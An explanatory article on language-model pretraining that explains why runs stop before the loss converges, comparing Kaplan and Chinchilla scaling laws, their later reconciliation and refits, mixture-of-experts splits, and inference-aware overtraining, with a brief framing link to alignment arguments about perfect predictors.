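# Why language-model pretraining stops before the loss converges, and what follows for arguments about perfect predictors

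## What would it mean for a language model's training to converge?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Pretraining, the first stage of building one, fits the network to a very large collection of text. Later stages turn the result into a chat assistant or a coding agent. In the everyday sense, training has converged when more of it brings no useful gain. This description is incomplete for language models because the gains can stop for different reasons: whatever the network still fails to predict may be unpredictable, the network may be too small, or there may be no more text.

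### Next-token prediction and the loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The output depends on the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. N is the number of parameters.

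The loss measures how well the model's probabilities fit the text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, measured in nats. Suppose a text continues with "strong coffee", and the model gave "strong" a probability of 0.5 and then "coffee" a probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.69 nats for the first token and 2.30 for the second, an average of 1.50. A model that gave the correct token a probability of about 0.22 every time would have the same average loss.

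The loss on ordinary text cannot fall to zero. If writers finish a sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats whichever word comes. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 nats in half the cases and 2.30 in the other half, an average of 1.20. The even split gives the lowest average loss. A perfect predictor, which gives every possible next token its true probability, would therefore still have a loss above zero. That loss is the entropy of the text, and any loss a real model has above it comes from wrong probabilities.

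### Batches, epochs and cost

Training starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times. In each step, the software computes the loss on a batch of text, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent ("stochastic" because each batch is a sample of the text). Most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per batch, or about 131 billion tokens in total. Their collection of web text held about 23 billion tokens, so each of these runs went through it more than five times.

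An epoch is one full pass over a set of training text, and a single run can have different epoch counts for different sources. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The run went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered only about an eighth of the available GitHub code.

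The loss that matters is the loss on text outside the training set, and "loss" alone refers to that here. A network can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing passages, which doesn't help it predict new ones. A network overfits when it gets better on the training text while getting worse on unseen text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) produced overfitting in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by limiting the training text to 200 million tokens. For a network of 300 million parameters, repeating the text lowered the loss at first, then raised it after too many epochs. Increasing the network's size had a similar effect. Under the standard training recipe, a network of 1.4 billion parameters ended with a higher loss than one of 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of epochs for each.

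During a single pass over the data, the average training loss over the latest batches approximates the loss on unseen text, because the model has not trained on those batches before. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) points this out. Hoffmann and colleagues use the smoothed training loss in place of a separate test for the same reason.

The cost of training follows from simple counting. To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Working out the direction in which to move each weight takes about twice as many again. The total is 6N per token, so training on D tokens costs

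C = 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues introduced the rule as an estimate that omits some smaller operations. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for six networks of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the two agreed to within about ten percent. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. D here counts fresh tokens, meaning tokens the model has not trained on before, but processing a repeated token takes just as much compute. Under the rule, halving the text and doubling the network's size leaves the total compute unchanged.

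### What the loss formula separates

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict the loss from N, D or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this one for training in a single pass:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E, A, B, a and b are positive constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size. Even the best possible setting of N parameters predicts less well than a perfect predictor, though the gap shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by limited training, since a real run takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

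The split comes from comparing three predictors. The perfect predictor has loss E. The size term is the extra loss of the best network with N parameters, where "best" means best on all text of the relevant kind, not just on a sample. The training term is the extra loss, compared with that best network, of the network that one pass over D tokens actually produces. E and the two terms add up to the actual loss by construction. Hoffmann and colleagues also assume that the size term shrinks as a power of N and that the training term shrinks as a power of D, regardless of N. They take these assumptions from theory and then fit the formula to data.

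They also consider the network that would fit the D training tokens as closely as N parameters allow. They note that nobody obtains this network in practice, because training typically makes only one pass over the tokens. The formula therefore accounts for unfinished training.

### Three floors

The formula has more than one floor to which the loss could converge. If D grows without limit while N stays fixed, the training term vanishes and the loss approaches E + A/N^a. This is the model-size floor, the lowest loss that a model of a given size would reach on unlimited fresh text. If N and D both grow without limit, the loss approaches E, the entropy floor. Kaplan and colleagues did not know its value and saw no sign in 2020 that their models were approaching it.

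The fixed-corpus floor is the lowest loss reachable from a given body of text with unlimited compute. The formula alone doesn't give this floor. Its loss approaches E + B/D^b as N grows with D fixed, but that assumes one pass over the text, and unlimited compute would also allow more passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) extends the formula by counting each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction of a fresh one. In the paper's fits, these fractions add up to a finite total, so the loss levels off above E however long training continues.

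The level at which the loss settles depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues stopped larger networks from doing worse by strengthening weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, in some cases to thirty times the usual amount or more. The loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, so they could estimate the level it was approaching. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks led to an even lower level from the same 200 million tokens. Any estimate of the lowest loss achievable from a fixed corpus is therefore an upper bound, because a better method may reach a lower loss.

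A model's loss can be very close to one floor and far from another. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how.

| | Small model, long training | Large model, short training |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable text (E) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Too small a model | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Too little training | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Loss in nats | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Distance above its model-size floor | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Distance above the entropy floor | 0.62 | 0.45 |

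The large model predicts better than the small one, even though only the small one has effectively converged to its model-size floor. Suppose a second large model has far less text, and its developers repeat that text until further passes stop helping. Its loss stops falling at 2.25 nats, which is still 0.70 above its model-size floor because that much of the training term remains. Even an infinitely large network would lower the loss on this text by only another 0.05, but fresh text would improve the model at once.

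Qin and colleagues similarly sort training runs by the resource that limits them. A run is compute-bound if more training on the same text would still lower the loss, data-bound if only new text would, and model-bound if only a larger network would. Their experiments stop at 600 million parameters, so their boundaries for larger models are extrapolations.

An overtrained model has had more training tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal number, which is set by the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The best-known rule puts that split at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Kim and colleagues describe developers going to 2,000 when they want a small model that takes little compute to run. Overtraining is different from overfitting, because an overtrained model keeps improving on unseen text as long as its training text is fresh, though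 only slowly as it nears its model-size floor. The 300-million-parameter network that overfitted in Kim and colleagues' experiments had less than one fresh token per parameter.

### When the loss stops and the weights do not

In mathematics, an optimisation converges when its variables settle at a point. A neural network's variables are its weights, which can keep moving after the loss has levelled off. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained small networks of about 820,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. All of them reached zero error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving through regions of practically flat loss as training continued to epoch 200. Lipton allowed that weights might stop moving on tasks where the loss cannot get close to zero, and language modelling is such a task.

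The weights may never settle, because unpredictable text makes every batch a little different, and so each step still moves them even when the moves cancel on average. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that weights under stochastic gradient descent often oscillate indefinitely.

Recent evidence from a language model shows that weight movement is a poor gauge of convergence. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) examined Olmo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from the middle of training. Two late stretches of pretraining each moved the weights by more than a third of their overall size. Yet a measure of the effect on the model's next-token probabilities was 0.78 and 0.95 times that of a random weight change of the same size. Long stretches within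 the main phase of pretraining gave similar ratios on prose, but ratios of up to 25 on mathematics and code. The measure is based on the effect of very small steps around one checkpoint, so it does not show how far the loss fell over each stretch.

Weights can also stop changing while the loss could still fall. Developers shrink the step size as a run proceeds, to a tenth of its peak in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and to zero in most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs. The weights stop changing at the end of such a schedule because the schedule has ended, however far the loss is from any minimum.

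A model at the entropy floor can still change in ways that make it more useful for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from rules they had written, which let them compute its entropy exactly. Their networks filled in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one, but the loss works the same way. On one such text, the loss of a 41-million-parameter network flattened close to the minimum of 3.196 nats. With further training, the loss hardly moved, but the network's internal representations became more useful for a separate classification task. Liu and colleagues thought that reaching this point on real text at a large scale would take too much computation to be feasible.

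### The puzzle

With a fixed dataset, the obvious procedure is to train until the loss on unseen text stops falling, and early language models were trained with many passes over the same text. Komatsuzaki lists 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT and 40 for Google's BERT, both from 2018. Within a year of that list, Kaplan and colleagues included "Convergence is inefficient" among their main findings. They got the best results for a fixed compute budget by training very large models and stopping well short of convergence. Since then, pretraining of large language models has generally ended while the loss was still falling.

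Some arguments about AI nevertheless start from the end point that such training does not reach. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines when a training objective is safe to aim for in terms of models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". A footnote explains this limit as optimal loss on every data point the model encounters. The definition does not depend on anyone building such a model. *The Limit of Language Models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger claim, that models optimised to predict humanity's text converge, in the limit, towards general intelligence. Whether we can learn anything about an actual model from either idea depends on which loss floor the idea assumes and how far above that floor developers choose to stop training.

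## Why does the best use of a fixed compute budget stop short of convergence?

A developer planning a large pretraining run usually knows the compute budget in advance, from the number of chips available and how long they can run. Under the rule C = 6ND, this budget fixes the product of model size and training tokens, so the same compute can train a small model on many tokens or a large model on few. Training until the loss is close to the lowest a model of that size can reach requires a small model and a very large number of tokens. Some larger model trained on fewer tokens will reach a lower loss with the same compute, even though it stops further from convergence.

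### Kaplan and colleagues: stop at 10% above the converged loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Apart from an irregular stretch at the start of each run, one formula described how the loss fell during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of updates to the weights, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The term with N is the model's converged loss, or model-size floor. The term with S is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. The formula has no separate constant for the unpredictability of text.

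Doubling the number of updates cuts the S term by about 40%, while doubling the size of the model cuts the N term by only about 5%. Late in a run, however, the S term is so small that 40% of it is less than 5% of the N term. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, for a fixed amount of compute, a run should stop when the S term is about a tenth of the N term, which puts the loss about 10% above the model's converged loss. This percentage is the same for every budget.

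Researchers at the time typically trained until a model appeared to be close to convergence, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean about 2% above the converged loss. They compared this with training a larger model to the same loss and stopping at 10% above its own converged loss. The larger model has 2.7 times as many parameters and needs 7.7 times fewer updates. Each update takes 2.7 times as much compute, but the whole run uses 65% less. The larger model saves compute because it would converge to a lower loss, so it reaches the target while its loss is still falling quickly. The smaller model reaches the target only at the flat end of its training curve, where each further update reduces the loss very little. Kaplan and colleagues calculated these figures from their fitted formula and did not measure them on matched pairs of runs.

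The model size does not have to be exactly optimal. By the same formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach a given loss. A model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45% fewer updates, which can shorten the run if enough chips can work in parallel.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that, as the compute budget C grows, the optimal model size rises as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. But if both trends continued to models of around a trillion parameters, the predicted loss would fall below the minimum given by their separate law for dataset size for so little text. They concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point.

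The largest models of the next two years trained on very little text for their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### Hoffmann and colleagues: about 20 tokens per parameter

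Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, they then looked up which run had the lowest loss at that point.
- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and spent each one on models of many different sizes. Plotting final loss against model size gave a valley for each budget, and the bottom of the valley was the optimal size.
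- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from the formula.

The optimal model size grew as C^0.50 according to the training curves, C^0.49 according to the valleys and C^0.46 according to the formula. All three exponents are well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, and they imply that developers should increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportions. Based on the training curves, the optimum is 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion, which is where the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from. Two further sets of runs gave exponents of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code.

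For Gopher's budget, the three methods suggested a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

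The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the software rule that turns each batch's result into weight changes). Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller experiments showed that this change lowers the loss by itself. They also ran a better-controlled test with a budget of 10^21 FLOP per model, for which the best size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law and 2.86 billion under their own. They trained one model close to each size, with the same proportions and batch size, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss.

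Hoffmann and colleagues say that they agree with the earlier study on stopping before convergence and differ only in the number of tokens they recommend.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the step size that developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so they measured a short run's loss partway through a long run, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

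Later experiments showed that this was not the main cause. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the old result and then corrected one feature of the setup at a time. They used models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The table shows the exponent of C in the optimal model size after each correction.

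| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| + count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| + shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| + match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| + tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

(The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave 0.88. They arrived at 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.)

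The problems whose correction mattered most were severe for small models and faded as models grew. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Porian and colleagues' models, this understated the compute by about 10% for the largest and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the whole optimal run at small budgets. Small models therefore had to train for longer than they should have to get past it. The batches were also so large that an optimal run at a small budget consisted of only a few hundred updates. When small models need too many tokens, the best size at small budgets looks smaller than it is, so the best size appears to grow too steeply as the budget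 rises.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, which translate each token into the numbers the network works with. These are a negligible part of a large model but can be more than half of a very small one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and left the embedding parameters out of the count. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants they used. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

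Porian and colleagues note that Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem, which may be why Pearce and Song's account reproduces the adjusted exponent of 0.73 but not the raw one of 0.88. The two explanations otherwise overlap, and both studies found equal scaling in runs without learning-rate decay. Both also used models with far fewer than the 16 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues reached.

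Small differences in a scaling law's exponent lead to very large differences in the recommended model size when developers extrapolate. At Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues' law recommends a model of about 800 billion parameters, more than eleven times Chinchilla's size.

### Deriving the stopping condition

The three-term formula shows why an efficient run ends before convergence. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and keeps the budget the same. The number of training tokens then has to fall by about 1%. The size term, A/N^a, shrinks by a percent of its value, and the training term, B/D^b, grows by b percent of its value. If the reduction is larger than the increase, the original model was too small. If the increase is larger, the original model was too big. At the best split the two changes cancel:

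a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Calculus gives the same answer. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula with N as its only variable. Its derivative is zero when

−a × A/N^(a+1) + b × B × (6/C)^b × N^(b−1) = 0,

and multiplying by N gives the condition above.

The condition is equivalent to B/D^b = (a/b) × A/N^a. At the optimum, the loss from too little training is therefore a fixed multiple, a/b, of the loss from too small a model. Both terms shrink as the budget grows, but the training term stays above zero as long as the size term does. A model at its model-size floor has a training term of zero, so it cannot satisfy the condition. Close to the floor, using the next FLOP for a bigger model reduces the loss more than using it for a longer run, because the training term is already near zero and the size term is not.

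Kaplan and colleagues' 10% rule is the same condition with different constants. In their formula, the exponent for updates is ten times the exponent for size, so at the best stopping point the S term is a tenth of the N term. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the two exponents are similar, so the two terms are also similar at the best stopping point.

Solving the condition for N and D gives the optimal split for any budget:

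N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If a is larger than b, that number rises with the compute budget.

The formula assumes that the size term does not depend on D, nor the training term on N, which is only approximately true. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which model size and training text interact, as they did in one of Kaplan and colleagues' equations. On one large set of runs, including the interaction reduced the error in predicting the loss of larger models than those in the fit from 1.48 to 0.47, and the error for longer runs from 1.98 to 0.88. For runs far outside the fitted range, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. An interaction would mean that the two sources of loss do not keep exactly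 the same ratio at every budget, but training to convergence would still be inefficient. Once a model reaches its model-size floor, extra tokens would not lower its loss, so the developer could always do better by moving some compute from the longer run to a larger model. This argument assumes only that larger models have lower floors and that there is enough fresh text.

### Two sets of constants

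The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published disagreed with the results of their other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) explains why. DeepMind has never released the individual runs' losses, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed them from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses, and refitted the formula.

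| | Published fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Training term ÷ size term at the optimum (a/b) | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Optimal parameters for 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Optimal tokens for 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The first five rows come from Besiroglu and colleagues, and the last three follow from the formulas above. The published column uses the more precise values that Besiroglu's team found in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The paper itself rounds b to 0.28, which inflates the training term by about 13% for a typical run.

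The software that fitted the formula caused a larger problem than rounding did, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the software stopped before finding the best constants, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The early stop also explains the very narrow margins of error in the paper. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

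Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20. The refit therefore agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the model they trained. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in various ways and also found the guidance robust.

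The refit is also uncertain. The colours in the figure give each loss only to within about 0.01 nats. The standard error is about 0.02 for each exponent, 0.03 for E, and more than half of the estimate for B. The largest model in the reconstructed data has 16 billion parameters and the longest run has 318 billion tokens, so any calculation at Chinchilla's scale is an extrapolation. The refit estimates the balance between the terms more reliably than it estimates E, which matters for judging how far a model is from perfect prediction.

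### One budget split three ways

The table shows the losses, calculated with the refitted constants, from spending Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP on each of three models. Losses are in nats, and each total includes E. The 280-billion-parameter model is close to Gopher, which was trained on slightly less text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Training term | Loss |
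|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8 trillion | 980 | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The model with 10 billion parameters is the closest to convergence and has the highest loss. Its model-size floor is E plus its size term, or about 1.978 nats. Even with unlimited fresh text and compute, its loss would stay slightly above what the 70-billion-parameter model reaches on this budget.

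Comparing two ways to spend slightly more compute shows whether a model has too few parameters or too few training tokens for its budget. For the 10-billion-parameter model, spending 1% more compute on parameters would lower the loss about four times as much as spending it on tokens. For the 280-billion-parameter model, spending it on tokens would lower the loss about 2.6 times as much as spending it on parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two options are almost equally good.

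For a fixed compute budget, missing the optimal model size raises the loss only slightly. The loss is 0.04 nats higher for a model seven times too small and 0.02 nats higher for one four times too large. For a model half or twice the optimal size, it is about 0.005 nats higher, and a run that split compute optimally between model size and training data would reach the same loss with about 16% less compute.

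Larger errors in splitting the budget between model size and training data add little to the loss in nats but waste a lot of compute. An optimally split run could match the loss of the 280-billion-parameter model with 53% of the budget, and that of the 10-billion-parameter model with 27%. The 10-billion-parameter model may still be the better choice for a developer who expects heavy use, because it takes a seventh as much compute per token to run as the optimal model for the full budget.

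### Larger budgets and other architectures

Twenty tokens per parameter is an estimate for one type of model, one collection of text and a limited range of budgets. Meta made its own estimate for its largest Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP and found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. In the resulting fit, the optimal number of tokens grew with the compute budget C as C^0.53, slightly faster than the optimal model size. Extrapolating the fit to the planned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta chose a model size of 405 billion parameters.

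Meta's researchers also found that the curves of loss against model size became flatter near their minimum as compute budgets grew, and concluded that the exact split between model size and training data would matter little. The curves flatten because the model-size and data terms in the loss formula both shrink with scale, so the same relative error in model size changes the loss by fewer nats. The Besiroglu refit puts the optimum at about 17 tokens per parameter for this budget, but by its constants, using 41 would raise the loss by only about 0.001 nats. This flatness also makes the best ratio hard to measure, which helps explain why careful studies arrive at different values.

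The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the architecture. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with xLSTM, an alternative whose compute grows more slowly with the length of the text. The optimal ratio was higher for transformers. It fell for both designs as models grew, whereas it rose in Meta's fit. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite evidence that higher-quality text lowers the optimal ratio.

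### Mixture-of-experts models

The models discussed so far are dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with a set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are its active parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so adding experts increases the total number of parameters with little effect on compute.

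This changes the best split. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted one formula to more than 280 training runs of dense models and of mixture-of-experts models whose router sent each token to a single expert. The table shows the paper's optimal splits for two budgets, with ratios calculated from its numbers.

| Experts | Active parameters, 10^20 FLOP | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters, 10^22 FLOP | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
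|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 5.7 | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 |
| 8 | 0.99 billion | 17 billion | 17 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8.0 |
| 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

With more experts, the best model has fewer active parameters and trains on more text. The direction of this change is more reliable than the numbers. Even for dense models, this fit puts the optimum near 5 tokens per parameter, far below 20, and the results for the larger budget are extrapolated, because the biggest model in the experiments had 2.7 billion active parameters.

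Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found an effect in the same direction and offered an explanation. Experts add capacity to fit the text without increasing the compute per token, so the developer can use fewer active parameters and train on more tokens with the compute saved. In the stopping condition, the experts have already removed part of the size term, so compute lowers the loss more when it is used for a longer run.

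For any fixed number of experts, Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula has the same three-term form as Hoffmann and colleagues', with different constants. At the optimum, the training term is therefore again a fixed multiple of the size term, so the optimum still lies short of convergence.

Experts add little compute, but storing them and moving data between chips slows training, and a FLOP count leaves this work out. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) studied the effect in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, using models of up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling as the inactive share of the parameters rose, up to 98.5%, the limit of their data. When they instead fixed the hardware and the time, at four server nodes for five days, the best inactive share was below 98.5%, and the predicted loss there was 0.031 nats lower than at 98.5%.

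Pretraining loss may also overstate these models' abilities. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those with a larger inactive share did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they do less computation per token when answering.

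## Why are small models trained far past the compute-optimal point?

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to process each token of a prompt or answer, so a smaller model saves compute on every token. Developers can often make up for its size by training it on more text. They do this extra training only once, and the compute saved grows with use.

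### The lifetime cost of a model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs together. If a model serves T tokens over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers, its total cost in FLOP is

6ND + 2NT.

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of training compute, whereas Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the model size N and number of training tokens D that reach it at the lowest total cost of training and inference.

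One of their examples compares a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1.56 trillion tokens with a 16.4-billion-parameter model trained on 3.27 trillion. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, both have a loss of 1.96 nats, and the larger model is compute-optimal, which is why it has 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Training the smaller model takes 4.1 × 10^22 more FLOP, but it saves 27.2 billion FLOP on each token it serves (32.8 billion instead of 60 billion). Dividing the extra training compute by this saving shows that the two models break even at about 1.5 trillion served tokens.

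| Tokens served | 30 billion parameters, total FLOP | 16.4 billion parameters, total FLOP | Difference for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 × 10^23 | 3.22 × 10^23 | +15% |
| 1.5 trillion | 3.71 × 10^23 | 3.71 × 10^23 | 0% |
| 5 trillion | 5.81 × 10^23 | 4.86 × 10^23 | −16% |
| 20 trillion | 14.8 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^23 | −34% |

A service that handles a billion tokens a day would take about four years to reach the break-even point of 1.5 trillion tokens, but the largest services are much busier. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, cite OpenAI's statement in March 2026 that its programming interface processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, about 2.5 times as many as six months earlier. At that rate, 1.5 trillion tokens take 100 minutes, although OpenAI's total covers several models. Developers also run models for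 their own purposes, such as reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts accounts for much of that stage's compute.

Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, object that the calculation is impractical because a developer would have to estimate before training how many tokens the model will serve. In the example, however, a rough forecast is enough to choose between the two models, because a wrong guess does limited harm. If nobody uses the smaller model, the developer has spent 15% more than necessary. If demand is very high, the saving approaches 45%, the difference in size between the two models.

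The constants in the loss formula are a larger source of uncertainty. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, less of the 30-billion-parameter model's loss comes from too little training, so extra text is a weaker substitute for size. The smaller model would then need about 5.1 trillion tokens to match the larger one, and the break-even point would rise from 1.5 to 8.3 trillion served tokens. Overtraining would still be worthwhile for a heavily used model, but a developer who overestimated demand could waste much more. With no users, the smaller model would have used 80% more compute than the larger one.

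### How serving moves the stopping point

Without serving costs, the best split between model size and text satisfies a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. Minimising the lifetime cost instead gives

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b × (1 + T/(3D)).

The new factor appears because a 1% larger model needs 1% more compute for both training and serving, while 1% more training tokens raises only the training compute. When T is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training, so a 1% increase in training tokens adds half as much compute as a 1% increase in model size. At the best split, the ratio of the loss from too little training to the loss from too small a model is then half what it would be without serving.

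The condition reduces to the old one when T is zero. For any finite T, the training term stays above zero, so even this developer stops before the model reaches its model-size floor. No general formula gives the best N and D directly, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically.

For light use, the model that minimizes lifetime compute is close to the compute-optimal one. To match a compute-optimal model of 7 billion parameters while serving 100 billion tokens, the calculation gives 6 billion parameters and 18% more training text. To match a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters while serving 10 trillion tokens, it gives 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text, which cuts lifetime compute by 28%.

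Counting in dollars favours small models much more strongly. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time moving weights from memory instead of calculating. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed when training or reading a prompt but only 1% when generating. They used cloud prices from the time and requests with a 70-token prompt and a 215-token answer. Under these assumptions, the cheapest model to reach the same target loss of 1.96 nats and serve about 5 trillion tokens had 8.58 billion parameters and trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 per parameter. Its estimated lifetime cost was $4.5 million, compared with $10.8 million for the 30-billion-parameter model.

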